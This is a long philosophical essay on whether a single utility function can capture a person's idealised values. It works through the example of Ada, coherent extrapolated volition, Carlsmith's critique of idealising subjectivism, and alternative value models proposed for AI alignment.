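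These replies make it plausible that an adviser could rank many pairs of lives well enough. They don't help much with close cases, such as the convent and the tours, and an exact utility function must assign numbers to those lives too. One commenter proposes that two lives are incomparable if some equally well-informed versions of you recommend one and some recommend the other. This is reasonable for Ada, but it leaves a gap in her preferences instead of giving her a single U.

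Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives up the idea that your preferences between two lives determine which is better for you. He argues that what matters is how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not how you would have felt about it from outside. Ada the nun could then rate the convent and Ada the musician could rate the tours, and nobody would have to appreciate both. But someone would still have to put the two ratings on a common scale, which is the same problem as comparing Ada's utilities with her brother's.

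### Whether people would agree with one another

Yudkowsky has a stronger hope for humanity as a whole. If three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, the idea of giving each a third will occur to all of them. He infers from such shared intuitions and the common design of human brains that many moral disagreements would disappear with enough knowledge and thought. He makes an exception for psychopaths and doesn't claim that agreement is certain.

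Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), sets this hope against another of Yudkowsky's views, that a very powerful AI whose goals differed even slightly from human values could create an almost worthless future. For example, an AI that understood everything about human happiness except boredom might replay one perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith asks why the same warning doesn't apply to two humans whose values differ slightly.

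A modest difference in how two people combine the same values can grow. Suppose Ada and her brother both value pleasure and contact with reality. Ada thinks each is worthless without the other, so she multiplies them, while her brother adds them.

| Option | Pleasure | Contact with reality | Ada's score | Her brother's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening of television | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| An evening with friends | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
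| A flourishing civilisation | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 80 |
| A universe of people in experience machines | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In ordinary life Ada and her brother agree, and both go out with their friends. But if an AI searches every possible future for the one her brother's function ranks highest, it chooses the experience machines, which supply wonderful experiences and cut people off from the world. Ada considers that future worthless. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to railway lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite ends of the region.

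Carlsmith thinks real people differ in this way. Some of his friends would happily live in experience machines, or repeat an ideal experience for ever. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering, often have the same habits of thought and read the same blogs. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer an empty one. Many people also care most about themselves and their own families, so even two people who are selfish in exactly the same way want different things.

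Carlsmith's friends might change their minds after reflection, but he calls the claim that nearly everyone would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He notes that Yudkowsky and his colleagues expect the first advanced AIs to have messy minds whose final goals will depend on how they happen to sort out their internal conflicts. Human minds are messy too. People have more in common with each other than with an AI, but nobody has shown that they have enough in common to converge.

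Taken to its end, this reasoning would have you trust only your present self with the future, since reading a book tomorrow might change your values. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He expects that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, and he thinks much of the problem comes from imagining a single agent with complete power. Societies already manage without shared utility functions, partly because checks and balances stop people from becoming dictators.

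A commenter objects that the argument implies ordinary population growth is a disaster, since every birth adds someone with different values and reduces your share of power. Hardly anyone would selfishly prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion on those grounds. This is a good reason not to fear people merely because their values differ from yours. It is a weaker reason to accept a proposal to optimise everything according to a single function, because no newborn child gains that much control.

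### Acting on several results

Yudkowsky replied to Herreshoff that an AI should act where the results agree and do nothing where they don't. Both of Ada's functions rank B above a lottery between A and C if the chance of A is below 20%, and both rank the lottery above B if that chance is above 60%. Between those figures the rankings differ, so the AI does nothing. The rule needs no weights or common scale, and it should protect Ada from anything that all her possible selves would hate.

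Dai doubted that there would be much agreement to act on, and asked what the AI would do if it found none. Yudkowsky suggested that most people wouldn't want an AI to turn them into paperclips. Dai replied that they hadn't yet heard the argument that would make them want it. Even if most orders of argument led to the same conclusion, he thought that conclusion might be accidental, and horrifying by present standards, because nothing in the origin of human minds prepared them to hear every possible argument. Another commenter asked whether an AI that controls the world can do nothing. Such an AI would be choosing how history goes even if it left things alone.

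About a decade later, a commenter on *The Meaning of Right* conceded that small differences would lead to different results but argued that this hardly matters. He imagined an AI that simulates a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, who live together in comfort for as long as they like and discuss what to do with the universe. The AI carries out a workable plan once a large majority of them supports it. Slightly different versions of this set-up might well choose different plans, but he would consider a future drawn at random from those plans a pretty good outcome.

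The figures for Ada partly support him. If the AI draws the wrong function, it either gives her the lottery when she would value B at 0.6, or gives her B when she would value it at 0.2. She loses 0.1 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, on a scale where A is worth 1 more than C. A process can have many possible results that are all much better than disaster. But the reply assumes that most procedures in the class are good, and he admits that it would fail if most of them went on deferring and delegating for ever. Also, if Ada's good is by definition whatever her reflection concludes, the AI's random draw would decide what is good for her.

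Some defenders of extrapolation recommend limiting it. One compares the process to finding the lowest point in a landscape that looks like a single smooth valley from a distance but contains many small hollows. If Ada were twice as intelligent and thought for ten times as long with ten times as much information, she might reach roughly the same conclusions by any route. With unlimited intelligence and time, she might reach any of many different conclusions, which correspond to the hollows. On this view, idealisation gives people a direction, but they should stop while the results are still stable. Moderation also suits people who don't feel bound by what a very different version of themselves would want. One of Yudkowsky's commenters said that if a computer proved he would devote his life to cleaning outhouses after hearing every argument, "so much the worse for the version of me" that had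 heard them.

Stability can't be the only test, though, because not reflecting at all gives the most stable result. A slave-owner who thought for another month might reliably go on owning slaves. The moderate idealiser needs some reason to think that the valley leads somewhere good, but so far anyone defending the view has offered only a guess that its sides are smooth.

In their essay, crazy88 and a co-author prefer a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of Ada, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade with one another as delegates. No delegate has to live several lives or undergo amnesia, and the parliament has to resolve the disagreement between Ada's successive selves. As with other simulated deliberations, some errors are acceptable if the result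 only has to guide an AI and doesn't define Ada's good.

Trading has an advantage over averaging, because it doesn't require measuring the two functions' utilities on one scale. Suppose 60 of 100 delegates hold Ada's first function and 40 hold the second. Every decision needs a two-thirds majority, so neither group can win alone. If the 40 care most about the choice between B and the lottery, and the 60 care most about something else, each group can give way on the matter it cares less about.

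The number of delegates each group has still matters a great deal. If the first group had 70 seats, it could win every vote and would have no reason to trade. The essay gives a more alarming version of this danger: if most of the lives Ada could lead would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random could produce a mostly insane parliament. No delegate will have experienced all the possible lives, so delegates may also misjudge the ones they missed. Sobel's worry about advisers who despise ordinary life still applies, since a parliament could vote that way too. Accurate simulations of Ada might also be people, with claims on whoever created them.

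### What evidence could show

Most of this argument depends on a question about human psychology that experiments could partly answer. Researchers could give people the same arguments in random orders, let them deliberate for an hour, a week or a year, and measure whether the groups' views grow closer. If the effect of the order faded with time, Herreshoff's worry would look less serious. If it lasted or grew, Ada's two functions would look realistic. To test agreement between people, researchers would have to follow individuals who started far apart and see whether more information and discussion brought them closer. To test Ngo's point, they would compare different methods of deliberation, such as solitary study and group debate. Researchers would also need to ask which gambles people would accept, because two people can agree on a ranking and still have very different utilities.

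Dai wrote that there seemed to be plenty of evidence that the order of moral arguments matters, but he didn't cite any. There is some experimental work on mood. Sinclair, Mark and Clore, in *Mood-related persuasion depends on (mis)attributions*, start from earlier findings that strong arguments persuade sad people but weak ones don't, while both persuade happy people about equally. They approached students on days with pleasant or unpleasant weather for a survey about higher education. They drew some students' attention to the weather as a source of their mood, then had the students listen to arguments. They concluded that the influence of mood depends on what people believe is causing it.

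This partly supports Herreshoff, since a sunny day shouldn't affect which arguments a person finds convincing. It also suggests a remedy, because a procedure could keep reminding Ada where her moods come from. But we can infer very little from a short survey about what would happen over centuries of reflection. The effect of one sunny day might fade within a week, or an argument Ada accepted that day might affect how she heard every later one.

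History gives a longer record, but it has happened only once. The spread of opposition to slavery looks like convergence, and may be, but societies influence one another, so they could also agree because one view spread first. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argues that when people imagine thinking things through, they follow fairly short chains of argument, perhaps fewer than a thousand steps. Their confidence that the reasoning would converge comes from those short cases, but an extrapolation would have to go much further.

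## Whether a utility function can capture the idealisation itself

Researchers can test whether people's views converge only after deciding which ways of changing someone's mind to count. Hypnosis and head injuries also change what people want, but nobody would include them in the experiment. If Ada's preferences obey the axioms, a utility function represents them equally well after ten years of careful reading or after a blow to the head. This suggests an argument that the formalism leaves out the idealisation itself:

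1. A utility function records how a person ranks lotteries over universe histories, and nothing else.
2. Substantive idealisation decides which ranking is the right one for her.
3. What makes one idealisation procedure better than another is a normative question, about how she ought to form her values, and the ranking doesn't contain the answer.
4. So anyone who defines a person's good by a utility function has already relied on an idealisation that the function doesn't supply.

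The conclusion could mean that no utility function can express the result of idealisation, that a utility function doesn't explain the result, or that nobody can use the formalism to choose an idealisation procedure.

### Expressing, explaining and choosing

The claim about expression is mostly false. If Ada's preferences after reflection satisfy the axioms, the representation theorem guarantees a function that expresses them, and if they contain gaps, a set of functions may express them. A function over histories can also express her preferences about reflection. Suppose she wants to become a doctor, but only if she makes the decision herself. Her utility function might give 0.9 to a history in which she thinks it over and goes to medical school, and 0.4 to a history that is the same except that a machine talks her into it.

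A utility function doesn't explain how idealisation produced the preferences it represents. Suppose one version of Ada spends ten years working in hospitals and concert halls, and ends up giving a life in music a utility of 1, medicine 0.7 and law 0. Another version ends up with the same three numbers after a head injury. Both have the same utility function U, so we can't tell from U which process produced it. We would need to know the process to correct a mistake we found later. If the hospitals had hidden their death rates from the first Ada, her 0.7 for medicine would need revising, but we couldn't tell from U by how much.

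For many purposes this hardly matters, and an engineer could store a record of Ada's ten years alongside U. The omission matters more if U is supposed to define her good. On the idealising subjectivism that Carlsmith examines, her idealised attitudes make things good for her. If there were objective values instead, a fully informed Ada might learn about them, and her attitudes would then match those values without creating them. The same U would represent her attitudes in both cases.

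The claim about choosing a procedure is the most problematic. Every procedure that ends in consistent preferences yields a utility function, so we can't use the axioms to pick between those procedures. Choosing a procedure is outside the theorem's scope, but it isn't clear what else Ada could use to choose one. On Carlsmith's picture, she has no "utility function slot" like Clippy's, and her values are whatever comes out of the procedure, so nobody can require the procedure to leave them unchanged. A subjectivist can't require the procedure to find the true values either, because she denies that there are any.

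### Galaxy Joe and the egoist novel

Most idealisers want the person to have full information, but Carlsmith doubts that anything like a human being could hold it. He imagines "galaxy Joe", an enhanced version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows ordinary Joe the world he himself likes best, where patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something ordinary Joe can't understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe feels drawn to creating a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

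By hypothesis, ordinary Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the procedure that produced him, but he still has to decide whether to trust that procedure. Suppose his present utility function gives the puppies 1 and the lights 0, while galaxy Joe's gives the puppies 0.001 and the lights 1. Both functions are consistent. Galaxy Joe may have found something precious that ordinary Joe can't see, or he may have become as foreign to him as Clippy.

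An ordinary book can raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care only about themselves. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. If your idealisation includes reading the novel, the result is an egoist's utility function. Otherwise, it may well be an altruist's. After reading the book you would call it a revelation, but now you might call it brainwashing. You already know exactly how it would change you, so better forecasting won't help you decide whether to read it.

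To tell persuasion from brainwashing, Carlsmith considers distrusting any influence that could have convinced you of anything at all. This test rules out a hypnotist. But people also grow attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel may pass the test, because it may be able to convince people only of egoism. The obvious justification for the test is that someone who can convince you of anything is a poor guide to the truth, but a subjectivist can't use that justification for values.

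### Three places to look for a procedure

A theorist could choose the idealisation procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, or base the choice on the person's actual attitudes or on those they would have after idealisation. Carlsmith finds problems with all three options.

Among procedures that don't depend on the person's attitudes, Carlsmith thinks full information is the most compelling. It prevents mistakes about means, though most of the changes that idealisers want go well beyond that. A better reason to favour it is that no further fact could show a person who knows everything that she was wrong. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but he raises the case of someone who would always deceive herself and close off inquiry if given the chance. It isn't obvious why her good should depend on a version of her who was forced to learn everything. Enlarging a mind is also a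 drastic step. Few owners deciding whether to put an old dog to sleep would ask what it would prefer if its mind were enlarged until it understood the universe, and someone who thinks humans are different has to explain why.

Full information also leaves Ada's conflicts unresolved. If, as David Hume argued, we can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake, then Ada could know everything about music and medicine and still have to decide how much each matters. The procedure therefore needs further rules, such as one for weighing a simple principle against a strong intuition about a particular case. One suggestion is to use whatever balance works in physics and mathematics, where we can check the answers. Carlsmith doesn't see why that balance should carry over to ethics. Physicists have a reason to favour simplicity if true physical theories are often simple, but a subjectivist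 doesn't think simplicity is a sign of anything in ethics.

Carlsmith has the same worry about calmness, empathy and freedom from bias. Each requirement brings in a value judgement that information can't justify, such as that Ada should decide in a cool hour rather than a passionate one. His own favourite idealisation shows how easily this happens. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that floats free of his body, can visit any place or time, and sees other people's lives as vividly as his own. He expects the ghost to lose interest in Carlsmith's status. Wei Dai replied that he had no reason to imagine his own idealised self this way, and that he still didn't know how idealisation should treat the desire for status. The reply seems right, because although detachment from one's own life may well be admirable, Carlsmith put it into the procedure at the start.

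Ada herself may supply the missing justification. She trusts her calm judgements more than her angry ones, so her procedure should include calm. This suits subjectivism well, but Ada may be as torn about procedures as she is about careers. Telling her to resolve this with the best procedure is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. She would choose something if we put her in a definite situation and made her choose, but her choice might depend on the weather or her breakfast, and then we could hardly call it her plan for working out her values.

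Someone's views about procedures may be clear but terrible. Ada may endorse a procedure that fixes her beliefs at twenty and never lets her re-examine them. If her endorsement is what makes a procedure right, she can't be wrong about which procedure to use, although she can be wrong about everything else. But people don't usually treat their methods as infallible. If Ada learnt that her favourite way of balancing principles against intuitions would lead her to abandon her friends, she might well reject the method instead.

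It would be circular to reject such a procedure on the grounds that nobody would endorse it if she were better informed and had thought about it more. This appeals to her idealised attitudes, and we were trying to find out how to idealise her.

### Procedures that endorse themselves

The circle is easier to see with some notation. Take two procedures, P and Q, and let E(X) be the procedure that Ada would endorse after going through X. The proposal is then that X is the right procedure if

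E(X) = X,

so that she would still endorse X after going through it. Mathematicians call such an X a fixed point of E.

Let P be ten years of wide reading without the egoist novel, and let Q be the same ten years with the novel. Ada is an altruist after P and relieved that she never read the novel, whereas after Q she is an egoist and grateful that she did. So E(P) = P and E(Q) = Q, which gives two fixed points and two utility functions.

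Now let P be solitary study and Q be group discussion. After studying alone, Ada suspects she missed objections other people would have raised, so she endorses group discussion. After group discussion, she suspects the others wore her down, so she endorses solitary study. This time E(P) = Q and E(Q) = P, so there is no fixed point.

In the only two other patterns for a pair of procedures, Ada endorses P whichever she went through, or Q whichever she went through, so there is exactly one fixed point. This doesn't guarantee success because, as Carlsmith points out, self-endorsement is easy to produce. Anyone who could brainwash you into maximising paperclips could probably also make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment. Having only one fixed point can make this problem worse.

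If someone told Carlsmith that his values are whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies checking each step, he would immediately wonder why there aren't a hundred copies, or a billion years. Suppose Ada considers a series of increasingly thorough procedures P₁, P₂, P₃, …, and after each one she can see how the next would have been better. Then E(Pₙ), the procedure she would endorse after going through Pₙ, is Pₙ₊₁ for every n. Add a cult, C, whose members never doubt it, so that E(C) = C. The cult is the only fixed point on the list, because its members see no room for improvement. Requiring self-endorsement would therefore leave Ada with the cult as her only option among these procedures.

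A defender could look at the results of the procedures and ignore what Ada endorses. If Pₙ leaves her giving B a utility of 0.6 + 0.1/n, the utilities converge to 0.6, and she doesn't need a final procedure. Carlsmith allows that something like this may happen. But someone still has to choose the series, and a series that began with the egoist novel might converge to 0.2 instead.

### Why anyone should idealise

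Some philosophers think subjectivists shouldn't idealise desires at all. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what reason they have to do so. He compares idealisation to looking after a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the battery, because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, you would have no such reason, since the watch would be right even with a flat battery. Subjectivists think that desires create value rather than merely detect it, so they seem to have no reason to improve the desires first.

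Subjectivists might idealise desires simply because actual desires give bad answers. Enoch objects that this is ad hoc, because a theory needs some rationale besides matching our judgements about cases. He doesn't think they can appeal to ordinary practice either. People trust a desire more when they can vividly imagine what they want, but he thinks this is because they implicitly believe in values that exist independently of their desires. He makes an exception for subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value. This exception is large, because it covers several of the best-known defenders of idealisation, including Brandt and Railton.

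Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that Enoch overlooked a simple rationale for idealising. Take a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they would make each other miserable. In a sense, she wants a marriage she has falsely imagined, not the one she would really have. Information makes her desires respond to the things they are supposed to be about.

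Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case toothpaste lingers on her tongue. They don't need to know in advance which flavour should win. The precautions help her learn what each flavour is really like, which is a fact about ice cream and her experience of it, not about value. Sobel adds that full information would be a strange choice for anyone trying to rig the result, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

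This is a good answer to Enoch about information. It doesn't justify making Ada consistent, removing her hatreds or having her grow up with other people, since those changes affect Ada herself rather than her knowledge of the options. The test works for ice cream because someone can learn what pistachio tastes like without becoming a different sort of person, but galaxy Joe can't learn everything without becoming one. The egoist novel may not improve its readers' forecasts at all. Enoch later maintained, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, that the original problem remains.

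We might also justify idealisation by its usefulness. Following Hume and Adam Smith, Kauppinen argues in *Fittingness and Idealization* that acting on our immediate attitudes causes practical problems, which we solve by discounting reactions that people have in certain circumstances. Different problems call for different ideal judges. His example is the pop star Lady Giga, who dresses brilliantly but treats her assistants badly. An ideal critic of style admires her, but an impartial moral judge doesn't. This rationale needs no independent values, and it explains why we idealise in several ways. It also leaves Ada with several ideal standpoints, and when they conflict she needs a further way to reach a single U. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has similarly complained that both critics and defenders of idealisation overlook how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be.

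In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) holds that a fact is a reason for you to do something if, were you rational, you would be disposed to do it because of that fact. He means "rational" in a fairly thin sense, close to choosing effective means to your ends. He deliberately leaves part of this standard open, and expects people to refine and negotiate it in the light of their experience and relationships. That seems a sensible way to treat a normative standard, but it can't yield an exact utility function while the negotiation continues.

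### Where the extrapolation starts and who judges it

Alex Flint, who works on AI alignment, raised more basic questions in 2022 about what in a person can become wise. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, depends on such a thing existing, but Flint thinks the proposal lacks a theory of it.

Flint starts with a robot vacuum cleaner, which should be very easy to extrapolate because it has a clear goal, a map of the house and a program for planning its route. If we give it a map of the whole Earth and a better planning program, it vacuums the Earth, but it never gains a broader perspective from which clean floors might matter less. A man who has always conformed to local customs might come to see, as he grew wiser, that the customs weren't so important, rather than just conform more efficiently. This is some of the best support for the argument that opened this section, because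 the robot is the only character with an explicit goal function, and substantive idealisation can't improve its goal.

Next, Flint imagines an AI that extrapolates a person and then acts on what she would dream about. Nobody would recommend this, but dreams and desires are both psychological phenomena, and we need a reason to consult one and not the other. The representation theorem applies to preferences, but it gives us no reason to think a wise person's wisdom is in her preferences. Altering the person so that she dreams about whatever she used to desire would not help, because that assumes desires were the right thing to consult.

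It is also unclear how much of a person the AI has to model. A table of how often each word follows each other word in Flint's tweets is, in a way, a model of Flint, but extrapolating it would never make it wise. A modern language model trained on someone's writing is much richer, but Flint doesn't think we know whether it is rich enough. The simulated surroundings matter too. Researchers who believed in astrology would build a world in which the planets governed people's lives. Someone who lived there long enough would become convinced of astrology, and the researchers could then mistake their own assumption for her wisdom.

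Somebody would have to notice such mistakes. As Flint understands the proposal, the designers shouldn't inspect the result before deciding whether to use it, because they might reject real wisdom that seems alien to them. But if they can't judge the result, they can't distinguish alien wisdom from nonsense. They could ask an earlier AI to work out what they meant by "extrapolate", but it may find that they had nothing definite in mind. A commenter replied that handing the problem on can still make progress, since people may be better at judging whether a machine has learnt their values than at writing those values down. The commenter conceded that this fails if people don't supply enough good information at each stage.

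### Forming values by living

Carlsmith's other objection is that idealising subjectivism makes people too passive. He borrows the contrast between passive and active ethics from the philosopher Ruth Chang. If Ada's good is whatever her idealised self would choose, her task in life is to guess what that choice would be, and she has no part in deciding what her good is.

The trouble becomes clearer if we suppose that Ada succeeds in becoming her idealised self. She now knows everything, and asks whether a life in music would be better for her than one in medicine. According to the definition, it would be better if she would believe so with full information. She has full information, so it is better if she believes it is. If she believes it, she is right, and if she believes the opposite, she is right about that too. The definition can't help her decide. (Carlsmith notes that a theory based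 on desires may escape this loop, since desires can arise without anyone deciding to have them.)

At some point, a person may have to commit herself to something without trying to match an earlier answer. If Ada's idealised self can do that, it's hard to see why Ada can't. People often form values this way as they live their lives. In one of Carlsmith's examples, you meet Suzy, a young doctor with a passion for Stoic philosophy. Her training takes her to Delaware and you go too, and before long you are reading Seneca and mixing with libertarians. Other versions of you would have met somebody else. The values you form with Suzy are still yours, and it would be odd to abandon them because most of your hypothetical selves took a different path.

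A friend of Carlsmith's was upset by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that his friend can reject that self, along with any procedure that leads to it. What we would become under certain conditions is just another fact about us, and we still have to choose how to respond to it. In his view, this would hold even if every procedure led to the same self.

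The objection is powerful against giving a hypothetical self the final word, but much weaker against asking its advice. Carlsmith still consults his ghosts, and finds their disagreements less troubling once he stops expecting any of them to settle what he should value. But idealisation was attractive because it explained how people can be mistaken about what to value. If our choices create our values, as his alternative holds, it is hard to see how some of those choices could be mistakes. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked this out. He expects creative choices to differ from arbitrary ones, such as picking between two identical tins of soup, partly because creative choices don't leave us indifferent.

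An idealiser can also include as much active living in the procedure as she likes. The idealised Ada could fall in love, move to Delaware and make commitments without consulting anybody. But if a machine acted on the idealised Ada's conclusions, the real Ada would live with the results of choices she never made.

### Building the procedure into the function

The most direct defence is to define U by the procedure, as Christiano did. The definition then shows where the numbers come from, which answers much of the complaint about explanation. If it also describes the procedure exactly, critics can examine it. But a different procedure could be defined just as exactly, so exactness gives us no reason to prefer Christiano's. Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, Christiano agreed that the idea doesn't really work as a definition of goodness. He thinks it is a useful heuristic while there are obvious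 improvements to make, such as removing the risk of extinction, because the improved people can then judge the next small step better than we can. He expects it to become much less useful once they have dealt with the obvious problems.

Another defence relies on the fact that a complete history includes everyone's deliberation. For each history h, let Vₕ be the utility function that Ada ends up with in h, and define

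U(h) = Vₕ(h).

This function scores a history by the values that Ada forms within it, so a machine that maximised the function would have some reason to let her think, but also a reason to change her. Suppose that in one history the machine leaves Ada alone, and she develops demanding standards, by which the history scores 0.7. In another, the machine hypnotises her into wanting nothing but paperclips and then makes as many as she could want. That history scores 1, so the machine would choose it over the first.

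We can repair this with a standard S for good deliberation. Let U(h) be Vₕ(h) if Ada's deliberation in h meets S, and 0 otherwise. If S forbids hypnosis, the paperclip history now scores 0. This function is legitimate, so premise 3 needs careful wording, because a ranking of histories can contain a standard for idealisation. But it can't contain a reason for adopting S instead of another standard, S′, that allows hypnosis. S′ also gives a legitimate function, and a machine would maximise it in the same way.

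Ada's own meta-preferences might supply the reason. Connie Rosati's version of this defence, which Sobel mentions but doesn't accept, gives authority to the desires a person would form in circumstances she trusts, provided she is "sober and aware" when deciding which circumstances to trust. This is better than deferring to whatever Ada currently thinks, and it doesn't require a vastly enlarged mind. Some defenders of coherent extrapolated volition similarly propose starting with changes that seem good from nearly any point of view, such as getting enough sleep, and then proceeding cautiously. Ada could also keep a copy of her earlier self with the power to veto later steps.

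The plan easily excludes head injuries, and it may be the best practical advice available. It handles the egoist novel less well, because an altruistic copy of Ada would veto the novel and an egoistic copy wouldn't, so the result would depend on her starting values. Being "sober and aware" is also a small idealisation, which a theorist chose for her. Critics of coherent extrapolated volition ask why some meta-preferences should have special authority. Most people think their moral views should be consistent, but they also think nobody should torture their families, and they hold the first conviction no more strongly than the second.

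A theorist who can't choose between procedures might give each of them some weight. This helps with the circle more than one might expect. Suppose that after P, Ada would put 90% of her trust in P and 10% in Q, while after Q she would put 20% in P and 80% in Q. We can look for a weight p on P that reproduces itself when we average these verdicts:

p = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p).

This gives p = ⅔, so P gets two-thirds of the weight and Q one-third. The method even works when each procedure leads Ada to endorse the other, since p = 1 − p gives each of them half. It doesn't determine the weights when each leads her to endorse only itself, because the equation becomes p = p, which any weight satisfies.

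The method also favours dogmatism. Suppose that after a modest procedure P, Ada would split her trust equally between P and the cult, while members of the cult put 99% of their trust in the cult. If p is P's weight, then p = 0.5p + 0.01(1 − p), so P gets about 2% and the cult about 98%. We could discount the cult for its overconfidence, but only by using a standard that doesn't come from the weights.

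It is also unclear what the weights would measure. If there is already a fact about what is good for Ada, a weight of two-thirds can be the probability that P would identify it. But if the procedure creates that fact, there is nothing beforehand to be uncertain about, and choosing the weights is just another way of choosing the procedure.

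## Accounts that represent reasons or processes in place of a single utility function

Choosing between idealisation procedures requires reasons, which a utility function cannot represent. Several authors want to replace the function with something that records a person's reasons or how her preferences form. As with the utility function, the question is whether a replacement would help anyone choose a procedure or only shift that choice to a less visible step.

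### Preferences with their reasons attached

"Preferable" is a thin concept, because it tells you only that one option ranks above another. "Honest", "beautiful" and "healthy" are thick concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluating it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from thick values like these. They propose modelling a human decision in three stages:

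1. **Evaluate.** A separate procedure for each value scores or ranks the options.
2. **Commensurate.** Another procedure weighs the values against each other as the context requires, and leaves options unranked where it can't.
3. **Decide.** The person acts on the resulting ranking, gaps included.

Suppose Ada gives a life in music 9 for beauty and 3 for helping people, and gives medicine 2 and 9. If she weighs the two values equally, music scores higher, 12 to 11. If she later learns that the hospitals hid their death rates, she might cut medicine's score for helping people from 9 to 6 and repeat the other two stages. With separate scores, she can see which one the false belief affected, whereas a single utility of 0.7 for medicine would not show her how much to revise it. The model also allows Ada to have weights for choosing how to spend a Saturday but none for choosing a career.

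This is an improvement, but the three stages describe how people decide now. Idealisation would change Ada's values and how she weighs them, and the model doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. To make that distinction, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues look to formal theories of reasoning about what one ought to want. One of these, published by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung in 1995, starts from a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. A set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack each other and the set counterattacks every argument that attacks a member.

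In the example of the novel that turns altruists into egoists, let *a* be the case for altruism and *e* the case for egoism, and suppose each attacks the other. Then {*a*} and {*e*} are both acceptable, and the theory gives no way to choose between them. Now suppose there is a third argument, *v*, that the novel persuades people only by flattering their vanity. If *v* attacks *e* and nothing attacks *v*, then *e* has no defence and {*a*, *v*} is acceptable. Reasons can therefore break a tie that self-endorsement could not, since each version of Ada endorsed the reading list that had produced her. But somebody has to judge whether *v* defeats *e*, and an egoist may well deny it. When nothing breaks the tie, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep both sets to avoid dogmatism.

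They don't want an AI to aim at idealised preferences in any case. Asking what a person would want if she were better informed works when her preferences change because she learns something. It doesn't help when her values drift or when she deliberately takes up a new way of life, because the new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones. They propose that an AI follow the norms of its social role, which for a general-purpose AI is that of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what Ada wants. If she is torn between two careers, it helps her understand both and takes no side. It lets her values grow without manipulating her, and it refuses to harm other people for her.

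An assistant like this doesn't need an exact utility for each career, but it does need to know which influences on Ada count as manipulation. The standard of "normatively acceptable" reflection is much the same as the one that defenders of a single utility function had to supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate the standard. That seems better than leaving it to one theorist, because people can object and renegotiate, but they can also agree on a bad standard.

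### Values as policies of attention

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises attempts to repair preferences by adding full information or removing biases. It argues that every such repair depends on a judgement about human flourishing that comes from outside the theory of preferences. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same preference ranking whether she is ambitious or is giving in to social pressure. Writing values down as plain text doesn't solve the problem either, because "Be helpful" doesn't settle what an AI should do for a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

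Their alternative is a family of "thick models of value". These restrict what can count as a value without specifying which values are correct, as a grammar restricts sentences without specifying what anyone should say. A value must be part of living well, which excludes mere means such as acquiring wealth. It must also be linked to situations or practices in which people use it, and it should stay useful across many people and contexts, as honesty does. Each new value must improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. If honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the person you are talking to might explain when each should come first, whereas a ranking would show only that someone's priorities had changed.

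Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed. It treats a value as a policy of attention, meaning what a person attends to when she makes a meaningful choice. Participants discussed with a language model how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they attended to whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience, and to how the choice fitted her own faith and conscience. People who disagree about abortion could share those concerns.

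Participants then judged whether a person becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in a particular situation. We can draw each judgement as an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one:

scripture → mentors → conscience.

The values and arrows form the moral graph, and an algorithm uses it to pick the wisest values for that situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value was not picked.

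The graph represents idealisation better than a utility function does, because people can inspect and dispute each step. But if a third group of participants drew an arrow from conscience back to scripture, the values would form a circle, like Francene's holidays, and the result would depend on how the designers' algorithm handled circles. Readers of the egoist novel would also draw the arrow between altruism and egoism in the opposite direction from everyone else. The 89% figure is good evidence that people accept the method, but much weaker evidence that its output is wise.

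### Preferences that form in interaction

Asking people what they want can change what they want. People favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use this and much other psychological evidence to argue that preferences have several layers, change over a lifetime and form partly through interaction. An AI that asks Ada which gambles she would accept may therefore be helping to create the utility function it is measuring.

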